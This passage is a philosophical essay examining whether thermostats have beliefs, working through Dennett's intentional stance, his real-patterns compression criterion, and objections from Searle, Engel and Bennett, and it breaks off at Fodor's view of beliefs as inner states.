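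*True Believers* makes the much stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To be a true believer is to be an intentional system, which Dennett redefines as one "whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". Similarly, to believe that it will rain is to be an intentional system whose best (most predictive) interpretation includes that belief. The requirement is stricter than before, "reliably and voluminously" instead of "at least sometimes", but Dennett now holds that a system that meets it has beliefs rather than mere whatnots.

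Dennett says that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon". We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would work doesn't depend on our choice. He compares the stance with astrology. If horoscopes really did predict some people's lives, we could call those people astrological systems, and it would be a fact about them that astrology worked. As far as we know there are no such people, but there are a great many intentional systems.

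When someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving himself, the strategy doesn't yield a stable interpretation, and Dennett thinks there may then be no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has. He thinks the chance that two radically different interpretations would fit a human being equally well is practically negligible, and he cites McCarthy's analogy with cryptograms in support.

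### Clams, apple trees and lightning

The strategy works best on people. We can see at once why Oxford shouldn't let each college create and award whatever degrees it liked, just by thinking about the reasons people would then have for acting. It also works on most other mammals, and trap designers rely on it. Dennett extends it to birds, fish, reptiles, insects, spiders and even clams. Using it, we predict that a clam that believes there is danger about will keep its shell closed until it is convinced that the danger has passed. We can also predict that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows that it would later lose its rook, and that a thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it believes the room is warm enough.

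Dennett extends the intentional stance even to plants and lightning. He advises people who live where there are late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring". An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so you can protect an underground water pump by making a better path more obvious.

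Dennett admits that this collection is motley, mixing serious ascriptions with teaching metaphors and perhaps "outright frauds". But he declines to separate the things that really have beliefs from those we merely find it handy to treat as if they did, because he thinks the task would either never end or end in an arbitrary ruling. He starts instead from the fact that the strategy works a little even in the worst cases.

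Lightning is the hardest of these cases to count as an intentional system. The electrician's description supports one useful prediction, about which path the current will take, and it is hard to see what further beliefs or wants would add. One prediction falls well short of making lightning "voluminously" predictable. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett writes that the physical stance is the only one available for things that are neither alive nor artefacts, which rules out the electrician's description.

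The intentional stance is better justified for clams and apple trees, because natural selection has shaped when a clam opens and when a tree blossoms, so we can ask when it would be best for them to do so. *Intentional Systems* makes the same point about creatures on a distant planet that are nothing like us. If we have reason to think they evolved by natural selection, we can work out what they need, ascribe matching goals and beliefs, and expect to predict their behavior fairly well before we know anything about their insides.

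### The lectern that wants to stay where it is

Dennett first presented *True Believers* as a lecture in Oxford, where he tested his definition of an intentional system on the lectern in the room. Suppose the lectern is fully rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does, but if this makes the lectern an intentional system, then anything is one.

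Dennett rules out the lectern as a believer because the intentional strategy gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and computers, the intentional strategy is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

Moving the lectern shows that we chose its beliefs and desires to fit its behaviour. Suppose two porters carry it out to the car park. An agent that wanted to be at the centre of the civilised world would try to get back, or at least show some sign of wanting to, but the lectern just stands there. We could say that it now believes the car park is the centre of the civilised world, or that it has given up hope. Either explanation would fit, but we would choose between them only after seeing what the lectern did, and we would need another the next time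 someone moved it.

The test therefore excludes lecterns, stones and anything else whose behaviour we have to know before we can say what it wants. McCarthy excluded stones by his criterion of economy. Both tests exclude the lectern, but McCarthy's depends on what the object does, while Dennett's, as he states it, depends on what we could already predict, which varies from person to person.

### Does the thermostat pass?

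Suppose someone who has never heard of bimetallic strips thinks her thermostat wants the house to be at 20 degrees. She can predict that the furnace will come on if she leaves the windows open in January, that it will stay off if she turns the dial down to 12, and that a lamp placed just under the thermostat will leave the house cold. For her, the thermostat clearly passes, because she didn't know these things beforehand, any of them could have turned out false, and she doesn't need a new explanation for each. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* makes a similar point about users, whose information about a thermostat is often easiest to express as what it believes and wants, even though repairmen manage without such descriptions.

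But an engineer who knows that the switch closes at 19 degrees and opens at 21 can make all the same predictions from that rule. Being told that the device also *wants* a room at 20 degrees doesn't help her predict anything more, which was the complaint about the lectern. Dennett grants this point about engineers, and calls the intentional interpretation of a simple thermostat "a handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people of limited mechanical aptitude. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett draws a harsher conclusion from a similar rule, with thresholds of 66 and 70 degrees Fahrenheit. He thinks we should reject the description in terms of goals as false, because a single mechanism explains everything that the goal was meant to explain.

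Even a thermostat's owner doesn't need the intentional stance. She can make the same predictions from the design stance, by assuming that the thermostat is designed to keep the house at 20 degrees. *Intentional Systems* says that we should expect the intentional stance to be useful when we have reason to think a system is well designed but doubt that we can practically predict it from the other stances. A thermostat meets only the first condition.

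Dennett can't let the engineer's knowledge settle whether something has beliefs, though. If it did, a thing could be a believer from one person's point of view and not from a cleverer person's, and he expects his readers to find that intolerable. It would also threaten our own status as believers, since Nozick's Martians could do without ascribing beliefs to us. He replies that the success or failure of the strategy, "were one to adopt it", is an objective matter, so it would work for the engineer even though she doesn't need it.

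This reply lets the thermostat count as an intentional system, but on its own it would let the lectern count too, because the strategy predicts the lectern perfectly as long as nobody moves it. Dennett excludes the lectern by also requiring a gain in predictive power, but that gain depends on who is predicting. One repair is to fix what a thing believes and wants, then ask whether those ascriptions keep giving correct predictions in new circumstances, such as when the lectern is moved, or have to be rewritten. The answer doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The thermostat passes this test and the lectern fails it, even if the engineer can predict the thermostat without ascribing beliefs and goals to it.

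The thermostat barely qualifies as an intentional system. It does only two things, and a single rule with two thresholds predicts both, so its behavior is reliably but hardly "voluminously" predictable. Dennett seems to agree. He calls it about "as degenerate a case of intentional system" as could hold our attention for more than a moment, and in *Kinds of Minds* he lists thermostats as "simple pseudoagents", though he still counts them as intentional systems.

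### "The A is too F"

Dennett, "going along with the gag", grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. It can believe that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is on or off, and that it should start the boiler if it wants the room warmer. McCarthy's list lacks the last two kinds of belief, so Dennett's thermostat, unlike McCarthy's, has different beliefs at 18:20 and 19:10 in the earlier example.

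Dennett immediately takes most of this back, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. So he replaces the words with letters. The device can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. With a different sensor and something different to switch on, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and we could read the letters in any of these ways:

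| | Heating | Water tank | Train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The A | the room | the tank | the train |
| Too F | too hot | too full | too fast |
| Too G | too cold | too empty | too slow |
| Do K | start the boiler | open the inlet | open the throttle |

The first column fits better than the others only because someone has connected the control mechanism to a temperature sensor and a boiler. Dennett thinks such a limited connection gives the device's states very little meaning.

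Dennett then adds to the thermostat step by step. He gives it an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and some geography, so that if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. He also has it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. The simple thermostat had one way of coming to believe that the room was too cold and one thing to do about it. The new device can reach that belief from what it sees, from what people tell it or from its location and the date, and can use it to decide whether to burn fuel, order more or look for draughts.

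If we moved this device to the water tank, its eye would have no shivering people to detect, and its dealings with fuel merchants wouldn't help fill the tank. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, and so the number of ways we could fill in the letters. Dennett also describes this in terms borrowed from logic, treating the device's internal states as a system of symbols. A *model* of the system is an assignment of things in the world to the symbols that makes it all come out right. As the device grows more complicated, fewer models are equally good, until in practice, though never in principle, only one is left.

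By then the device and its surroundings constrain each other. If we hold the device's state fixed, it will work properly only in a very specific environment. If we move it to a new environment, its sensors will register the change and put it into a new state that suits the new place. Dennett thinks this is what people mean when they say that an organism mirrors its environment or contains a representation of it. So what a belief is about depends on what in the world can cause it and what it leads to.

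Internal complexity alone can't determine what a belief is about, however. Dennett says the simple thermostat's belief is about one particular boiler because the device is fastened to that boiler. He says much the same about people. When you believe that the boiler is on, your belief is about the one in your own cellar. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet that matches ours in almost every detail and differs only in some way you can't detect. If someone instantly swapped you with your double there, you would never notice, and nothing in your head would show which planet's boilers your beliefs had been about. For you to miss the swap, the other planet would have to be a virtual replica of ours, but a thermostat would need a much less exact copy because it can't tell a room from a water tank.

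This is the background to Dennett's remark that there is "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really has an internal representation of the world. He has in mind a series from simple thermostats through fancier ones and household robots to us, in which each member's representation demands more of the world than the one before. No new ingredient enters along the way to turn a mere switch into a representation. But he says the differences are so great that understanding a simple intentional system from the inside gives us very little basis for understanding a human being.

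For Dennett, we first find that the intentional strategy works on a system, and then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations because of what they do in regulating its behaviour. Many people expect the reverse order, in which we find representations inside a system and then conclude that it has beliefs. Dennett thinks that this test, though apparently shallow, severely limits what a genuine believer can be like inside, since nothing simple could behave in so many fitting ways.

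*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* singles out a passage in which Dennett says that nothing without a great deal of structural complexity could be an intentional system "of any interest". Bennett would reword it to say that nothing simpler could be a *genuinely* intentional system. That change would exclude the thermostat, which Dennett's own wording includes as an uninteresting case.

### Why the strategy works on a thermostat

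Someone can use the intentional strategy without knowing why it works, just as an astrologer might know how to cast a horoscope without knowing why horoscopes worked, if they did. Dennett distinguishes two kinds of explanation for the strategy's success. One is that the thermostat is well designed, and its makers meant people to be able to understand and operate it this way. A dial marked in degrees, for example, lets the owner set a temperature as though she were telling the device what to want. Dennett calls this explanation true but not very informative, because it leaves out which features of the design produce the behaviour.

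The other answer describes the machinery, which in a thermostat is the bending strip, the contact and the band around the setpoint. This answer is complete and easy to find. It also explains why the strategy sometimes fails, for instance when a lamp warms the strip while the rest of the house is cold.

For people, the first kind of answer is that evolution has designed us to believe and want roughly what we ought to. Dennett considers this answer also true and equally uninformative. In 1981 he had no answer of the second kind for people. Many cognitive scientists thought each belief would turn out to correspond to a sentence-like state in the brain. Dennett expected some version of this idea to prove correct, but denied that the success of the intentional strategy guaranteed it.

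## When a pattern in behaviour counts as real

Even if we can predict a system very well by ascribing beliefs to it, a critic can ask whether the beliefs exist. Many philosophers think the answer must be yes or no. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends an intermediate position he calls mild realism, starting from his long-standing comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity.

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a point that physicists define in terms of the forces on an object, and there may be no matter at that point. A ring's centre of gravity, for example, lies in its hole. Critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were plainly useful fictions, since the Earth and the Moon do not really attract each other as two points, and he said Dennett wanted beliefs to be more than that. Fred Dretske thought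 centres of gravity were plainly real.

Dennett replies that he can define other points as precisely as centres of gravity, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point exists in whatever sense centres of gravity do, but nobody has any use for it. Centres of gravity have a better claim to be real because they help us represent real forces. Beliefs would have a similar claim if talking about them captured a real pattern in what people do, so he needs to explain when a pattern is real.

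### Nine hundred dots

Dennett's simplest case is a set of six pictures, or frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A computer program prints each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black squares, a pattern he calls *bar code*. The program also adds random noise. Frame D has hardly any, frames A and C have 25 per cent, and frame F has so much that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

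You can send someone an exact copy of any frame, even a random one, by stating the colour of every dot in order. This list, called the bit map, takes 900 bits. You can describe frame D in far fewer bits by saying that each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, and then listing the few exceptions. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett builds on this by saying that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

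Dennett points out that giving the frame a name and sending only the letter F would not shorten the message, because the name must belong to a system that could name any possible frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the names would have to run to 900 bits.

We can work out roughly how much noise the pattern survives. This calculation is an illustration and not Dennett's. Suppose each dot has the same chance p of coming out the wrong colour. The most efficient code spends more bits on unlikely events than on likely ones, with a length of about −log₂ of the probability, as Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, explains when he connects Dennett's criterion with theories of how brains learn. The average cost per dot is then

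H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If p is 1 per cent, about nine of the 900 dots are wrong, and each takes 6.6 bits, or about 60 bits in total. The other 891 take about 0.0145 bits each, which adds 13 bits.

| Noise | Average bits needed to record the noise in 900 dots |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the bar code adds a little to the length of the description. At 25 per cent noise, the description is still shorter than a list of every dot, though by less than a fifth, and at 50 per cent the saving disappears. Dennett accepts that frame F, which has 50 per cent noise, therefore contains no bar code, even though the same program produced it.

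The words "whether or not anyone can concoct it" matter because a pattern can be real even if an observer doesn't know an efficient way to describe it. The obvious method lists the exceptions by number, and each number up to 900 takes ten bits. At 10 per cent noise, the 90 exceptions would take 900 bits, as many as the frame itself, so someone who knew only this method would conclude that the frame had no pattern. A better code needs roughly half as many bits.

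Gładziejewski illustrates the same trade between simplicity and error with the string 0110111001101110. He counts the length of whatever the description repeats, plus one bit for each digit it gets wrong:

- "Repeat 01 eight times" costs 2 bits plus 10 for errors, so 12.
- "Repeat 01101111 twice" costs 8 plus 2, so 10.
- Copying out the string costs 16.

He prefers the second of his three descriptions. But "repeat 01101110 twice" fits exactly and has a length of 8, which makes it better than all three. This shorter description existed whether or not anyone had tried it.

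For many purposes an approximate description is enough. If we only care that a frame is bar code with 25 per cent noise, frames A and C show the same pattern, although their dots differ. Engineers make a similar choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. Dennett thinks the choice between a simple description with many errors and a complicated one with few depends on how much the errors matter to us and how much calculating we can manage. He allows that two rival patterns may be equally real in the same data.

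### A chess player made of cells

Dennett then moves to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, and otherwise it is off. Anyone who applies this rule carefully can predict the next state of the grid perfectly.

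One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears every four ticks one square further along a diagonal. The cells themselves never move; they only switch on and off. But someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict that one heading southeast will be ten squares further along after forty ticks, without applying the rule to any cell. She will sometimes be wrong, though, because stray debris can break a glider.

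Arrangements of Life cells can provably carry out any computation. Dennett cites William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal computer would need about ten trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, a screen showing it would be about three kilometres across.

Suppose such a machine is playing chess against itself. Someone who knew only the rule would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks to find out what comes next. Someone who realised it was playing chess, and had worked out which streams of gliders stand for which moves, could work out White's best move and expect the matching stream. She could be wrong, because the program may play badly. Dennett thinks this approach saves just as much work with people. It is easy to predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him, but hopeless to do it by tracing light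 into his eyes and signals along his nerves.

The starting grid and the rule already describe the machine's whole history exactly, and far more briefly than a list of every cell at every tick. So the chess description mainly saves calculation, whereas the pattern in the dots gave us a shorter description. It lets us predict the next move while ignoring almost everything about the individual cells. Dennett calls both kinds of saving compression. Predicting a small device takes very little calculation, so the saving in calculation there is small.

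McCarthy had used the same grid in 1979 to make the point about calculation. His draft *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975) recommends it as a simplified model of the world. In the published version he imagines robots made of Life cells that know the rule and the initial state of their world. They can simulate it, but the simulation runs more slowly than the world, so it never catches up with the present. No cleverer method could work for every arrangement, because a robot could use it to predict its own behaviour and then do something else. McCarthy therefore claimed that such robots would have to ascribe purposes and beliefs to one another.

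### One day's log from a thermostat

The earlier thermostat is set to 20 degrees and turns the furnace on at 19 and off at 21. Suppose the cold lasts 24 hours, and every minute someone records the temperature and whether the furnace is on. The log has 1,440 rows, so the furnace column takes 1,440 bits. Here are four ways to convey that column to someone who already has the temperatures, with English sentences counted at eight bits a character. All but the minute-by-minute list include one bit for whether the furnace was on at the start.

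| Description of the furnace column | One day | One week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minute by minute | 1,440 bits | 10,080 bits |
| A list of the times at which the furnace switched | 309 bits | 2,212 bits |
| "On at 19 or below, off at 21 or above, else no change." | 433 bits | 433 bits |
| "It wants the room OK, thinks it too cold at 19 or below and too hot at 21 or above, and acts on this." | 809 bits | 809 bits |

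Each of the last three descriptions is shorter than the minute-by-minute list, so by Dennett's criterion each describes a real pattern. The list of times is the shortest for one day, but it grows every day and can't be used to predict what will happen tomorrow. In such steady weather, "the furnace burns for 20 minutes in every 100" would also be a very short description, but it would fail as soon as it got warmer outside.

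The exact numbers depend on the wording and the code, but a better code is unlikely to make the belief-and-goal description shorter than the rule. That description has to contain both thresholds, because the beliefs change at those temperatures, and it adds the goal and the beliefs. We also have to work out that a furnace warms a room, and remember between the thresholds which message the thermostat sent last. For one device, then, describing a goal saves nothing over stating the rule.

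A shorter description of the goal gives worse predictions. Suppose we say only that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, and predict that it will heat whenever the room is colder than that. In each 100-minute cycle, the room spends 50 minutes below 20 and 50 above, and the furnace burns for ten minutes of each 50. So knowing that the room is below 20 doesn't help us predict whether the furnace is on at a given minute.

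Knowing the thermostat's goal helps more with the temperature column. If the log gives hundredths of a degree on a scale up to about 40, each reading takes 12 bits. If we know that every reading will be within a degree of 20, we need only 8, which saves 5,760 bits over the day, four times the size of the whole furnace column. But someone who knows the switching rule, and knows that the furnace is powerful enough, can save the same number of bits without ascribing a goal.

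For thermostats as a class, the goal description becomes useful when the switching rules differ. A difference in sensor isn't enough, because the same switching rule can describe a thermostat with an electronic sensor and one with a metal strip. But some thermostats need different rules. For example, a thermostat on an air conditioner switches on when the room is too hot. A thermostatic radiator valve opens and closes gradually and has no moment of switching on. A programmable thermostat may start heating before anyone is up. We would need a separate rule for each, while "it wants the room at its setting" covers them all and lets us predict roughly what temperature each room will end up at.

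However, the design stance again does just as well, because "it is built to keep the room at its setting" is about as short and covers the same devices. Compression therefore gives us no reason to prefer "wants" to "is built to". Predicting a radiator valve takes no further reasoning, but "it is built to win" predicts a chess machine's move only when someone works out the best move in the position, which means treating the machine as a rational player.

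### Is a short description enough?

Pascal Engel, a French philosopher who translated Dennett's *The Intentional Stance*, says in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* (1995) that the notion of a pattern is too weak and too indeterminate to support realism about beliefs.

Requiring only that a description be shorter than the bit map, the full record of the data, is a weak test for a real pattern. Dennett's Oxford lecture uses the example of a lectern. A minute-by-minute log of its position would repeat the same entry, and "it wants to stay where it is" would be far shorter than the log, so that description would pass the test. Dennett could accept that the pattern is real, because the lectern does stay where it is, but it hardly follows that the lectern wants to.

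A defender can set a stricter test, which requires an ascription to do better than the best description that doesn't mention beliefs or goals. The lectern fails this test because "it doesn't move" is shorter. The chess player passes if we count the calculation that the ascription saves. A single thermostat fails, and so does the class of thermostats if we can say what they are "built to" do without ascribing goals. So whether the thermostat's goal is a real pattern depends on which test we use, and Dennett states only the weaker one.

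The worry about indeterminacy is that there are too many patterns to choose from. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, points out that we can split any set of data into a pattern and leftover noise in infinitely many ways. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the height of the sea's surface. One is a bulge due to the Earth's rotation, another reflects uneven gravity, and smaller ones come from tides, currents and winds. He argues that no criterion, including economy of description, can separate real patterns from spurious ones, and that if any are real, all must be.

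I think a defender should concede part of this. Most ways of splitting the data don't shorten the description, because subtracting an arbitrary pattern from frame D leaves something that takes about as long to describe as a random frame. Those that do shorten it may all be real, as they seem to be for the sea. Tyler Millhouse proposes a stricter test in *Really Real Patterns* (2022), on which a physical system has a pattern only if a short computer program is enough to interpret it as having that pattern. According to a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, the more complex the interpretation we need, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The test would stop us reading a game of chess into the jostling molecules of a stone, since the program would have to contain the game. It wouldn't exclude the thermostat, which needs only a program that turns a few states into three sentences. The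 lectern would need an even shorter one, so Millhouse's test does more against arbitrary interpretations than against trivial ones.

Engel rejects the philosopher John Haugeland's suggestion that patterns might exist only in our recognising them, like a man's profile in a cloud, because whether data are random doesn't depend on who is looking. His main objection concerns how beliefs relate to the physical world. If the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs correspond to something physical, the two must be systematically correlated. If laws connect them, Dennett seems forced either to reduce beliefs to physical states, which he wanted to avoid, or to accept Jerry Fodor's demand for a matching pattern in the brain. If no laws connect them, the correlation looks like a coincidence.

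A defender has a good answer for thermostats. We can trace how a cold room closes the contact in any particular device, but the route differs between designs, so no single law connects "believes the room is too cold" with one kind of physical state. These different devices fit the same description because people designed them to control temperature and wouldn't keep buying ones that didn't. Dennett similarly says that selection preserves regularities that make for good design in living things, even in creatures that don't represent them, just as birds' wings respect the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. This explains why we should expect order in what people do, but not how one person's belief that it will rain is connected with her brain, and Engel can fairly say that he is still waiting for that explanation.

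He also asks what beliefs could cause if physical causes already account for behaviour. Dennett's example is a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing its lettering. Dennett holds that finding a difference of this kind, which we can test by experiment, is enough to find a cause. By that standard a thermostat's setting is a cause, since turning the dial changes the temperature of the room, while swapping the metal strip for an equally good sensor does not. Engel thinks this grants beliefs a causal role without explaining how they could have one alongside the physical causes.

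## Why critics deny that thermostats believe or want anything

Most critics of McCarthy and Dennett accept that it can be useful to talk about what a thermostat "thinks". But they deny that a thermostat has beliefs just because talking this way is useful, or even because it reliably predicts what the thermostat will do. Some think a thermostat is too simple to have beliefs, and others think McCarthy and Dennett have misunderstood what a belief is.

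### If thermostats have beliefs, what doesn't?

John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. In the passage that Futility Closet reprints, McCarthy lists nearly the same three beliefs as in his paper, with "just right" instead of "OK". Searle tells the story as a joke, but in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he takes the idea seriously for about a page.

The main target of that paper is what Searle calls strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He gets so good at following the rules that his written answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

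Searle says he won't argue for his starting point, which is that the study of the mind begins with such facts as that humans have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. Any theory that denies one of these facts is false, because the fact is a counterexample to it. On this view, McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has three beliefs is like a calculation that gives a field a negative area, in that we know there is a mistake before we find it.

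Searle then argues that a theory of the mind should tell us what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. A theory that says the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the sense that our spouses and children do can't tell us this, because it implies that "the mind is everywhere". He also insists that the difference between minds and other things must lie in the things themselves. Otherwise anyone could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

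Searle asks us to think hard for one minute about what it would take for a thermostat to have real beliefs. They would need a direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction, and they would have to be capable of being strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. The thermostat does reasonably well on direction of fit if we read that causally. But it can't believe weakly or nervously that the room is too cold, because its metal strip starts the furnace just as surely when it barely touches the contact as when it presses hard against it.

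We can also adapt Searle's Chinese room to the thermostat. Suppose a man sits in a sealed box with two lamps and a lever. He pushes the lever up when the blue lamp lights and pulls it down when the red lamp lights. He doesn't know that the blue lamp lights when a house cools to 19 degrees, that the red one lights when it warms to 21, or that the lever controls a furnace. He keeps the house near 20 degrees all winter without having any belief about its temperature. If a man can do the thermostat's whole job without such a belief, then a metal strip doing the same job is no evidence that the strip has one.

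McCarthy (1980) answers this kind of case in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He compares the man in the Chinese room to Mr Hyde, and the process the man carries out to Dr Jekyll, who shares Hyde's body. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll does, provided he meets certain other conditions for understanding. In the same way, McCarthy could say that the belief about the house belongs to the whole arrangement of lamps, man and lever. Searle finds it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could together understand what the man doesn't. The idea seems less absurd here, because we don't usually expect one part of a control system to know what the system controls.

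McCarthy replies that Searle has misunderstood him, and that he never held that all machinery, including telephones, light switches and calculators, has beliefs. He thinks it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only if this is the best way to express what someone knows about it, and if the beliefs meet conditions like the ones in his 1979 paper. Thermostats sometimes meet these conditions. For example, we can tell a child that if she holds a candle under the thermostat, she will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot, and it will turn off the furnace. The child already knows what it is to fool someone, so she can understand this without learning how the thermostat's metal strip works.

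This answers the complaint that the mind is everywhere. The sentence Searle quotes from McCarthy is about most machines "capable of problem solving performance". A light switch doesn't solve problems, so a theory can ascribe beliefs to thermostats without ascribing them to light switches. But in this reply the line between them depends on what somebody knows and how she can best express it, while Searle demanded a difference in the things themselves. An engineer can explain the candle trick with a strip and a contact, so for her the thermostat may not qualify as having beliefs. McCarthy would have done better to rest his reply on his 1979 criteria, which mostly concern the machine's own states and actions.

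The philosopher Mark Richard similarly argued that if Dennett can't say what isn't a belief, he can't say what is one either. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, replies that one successful prediction counts for little, which is why the lectern doesn't qualify. We can make as many new predictions about people as we like, and the vast majority do far better than chance, but with a thermostat we run out of new predictions almost at once. This gives Dennett a large difference in quantity between a thermostat and a spouse, whereas Searle wanted a difference in kind.

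Searle also argues that we naturally say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes, but he thinks the only real knowledge involved is ours. Dennett replies that our own purposes are derived too, from natural selection. After reading the paper that makes this argument, McCarthy wrote to Dennett in 1986 that he seemed to have "really fathomed" how the two of them differed from Searle.

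Searle ascribes beliefs to dogs and monkeys because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because we can see that they have eyes, noses and skin much like ours. He thinks we would also ascribe beliefs to a robot that behaved like a person, until we could explain its behaviour without supposing that it had a mind. Neither of Searle's reasons applies to a thermostat, which isn't made of anything like us and whose behaviour we can already explain.

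### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett turns the point about making sense of behaviour into a precise condition that applies whatever the thing is made of. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he places himself in Dennett's camp and asks why we shouldn't always prefer a chemical explanation of an animal's movements to one that mentions its wants, since chemical principles apply more widely and allow greater precision.

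One justification for explaining an animal's behaviour by what it wants is that we often don't know the chemical explanation. Another view is that we need no justification, because we are free to look at the animal however we like. Bennett thinks that Dennett often sounds as if he held the second view, and that this allows us to ascribe wants to thermostats too and "makes some people's blood boil". Bennett's own answer, which he calls the *unity condition*, is that we may explain behaviour by a want only when doing so unites pieces of behaviour that otherwise have nothing in common.

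He starts with an animal that fails it. Whenever this animal detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. The movements usually bring it food, but we can describe everything it does by linking one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement, without saying that it wants food.

Some animals get food in many ways. Sometimes a smell sets the animal off and sometimes a sound, and it may run, swim, climb or kill. The situations have in common only that the animal can do something in them that will bring it food, and the movements have in common only that they tend to bring it food. We can't describe either group without mentioning food, so we are entitled to mention food when we explain what the animal does.

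| | What the situations have in common | What the responses have in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tentacle-waver | A trace of one chemical | One sequence of movements |
| Thermostat | A strip that has cooled to 19 °C | One contact closes |
| Food-seeker | Only that food is available | Only that they tend to bring food |

Animals make mistakes, so Bennett loosens the condition. The situation only has to resemble, to the animal's senses, one in which it really could get food, and the movement only has to be one that would probably have worked in a situation of that kind. A fox that pounces on rustling leaves therefore still counts as trying to get food.

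The thermostat is in the same position as the tentacle-waver. It calls for heat whenever its strip cools to 19 degrees and its contact closes. If the furnace runs out of oil, the thermostat keeps its contact closed, whereas an animal that wanted warmth might move into the sun or curl up. Saying that the thermostat wants a warm room doesn't connect any behaviours that the switching rule doesn't already connect.

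A want should also help us predict behaviour we haven't seen before. If we have watched the food-seeker run, swim and climb, we may expect it to dig when its food is underground. Bennett sees two things that could justify this prediction: the animal may have evolved its many ways of getting food because they got food for its ancestors, or it may be able to learn for itself what works. He mentions that a certain kind of special creation would also justify it, but sets that aside. That possibility matters for thermostats because they do have creators. If the makers had equipped the device to warm the room by any available means, we could rely on the goal to predict new behaviour, but they gave it only a switch.

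The same simplicity makes it hard to say when a thermostat is wrong. Bennett imagines an animal that catches flies but sometimes swallows a bit of bark that blows past. We could say that it mistook the bark for a fly, or that it correctly believed it was getting something small and dark. We decide by looking at what else it does. If it has other ways of catching flies and ignores every other chance to eat bark, then it wants flies and was mistaken about the bark.

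When the candle heats the thermostat's strip, we could similarly say that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is hot, or that it rightly believes its strip is hot. Nothing else the thermostat does helps us decide between these descriptions. We prefer the first because the owner cares about the room. Bennett thinks this ambiguity doesn't matter much for simple devices, because we can say that they make no errors without having to say the same of animals.

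Bennett grants that a thermostat has the bare structure of wanting, in which a thing does A because it wants G and thinks that doing A will bring about G. An ordinary vending machine doesn't have this structure. The philosopher Ned Block had suggested that a vending machine wants coins, but Bennett calls this absurd because the machine does nothing to get coins into itself. He thinks the likeness between thermostats and thinking animals is real and worth pointing out, but not enough to justify speaking of a thermostat's thoughts and wants.

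Bennett asks for one system that does many things. McCarthy points out that "believes the room is too cold" applies to devices with different mechanisms, but this doesn't meet Bennett's condition because each device still does only one thing.

Dennett has a better reply, since his imaginary improved thermostat, which has an eye and an ear and deals with fuel merchants, meets the condition. The device gains a want at some point in the series of improvements, so Bennett and Dennett disagree only about the early versions, and perhaps not even about those. Bennett quotes Dennett's remark that finding a "much too simple mechanical explanation" disconfirms the fancier account in terms of beliefs. We have this kind of explanation for the ordinary thermostat, so the remark is hard to reconcile with counting that thermostat as an intentional system.

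### Do beliefs have to be inside?

Dennett judges whether a system has beliefs by what it does. Jerry Fodor and many others think that a belief must be a state in the believer's head. This view is attractive because it makes beliefs causes. Nora goes to the kitchen because she believes that there is tea there. It is hard to see how a pattern in her behaviour could cause the behaviour that makes up the pattern, but a state in her head could cause it.

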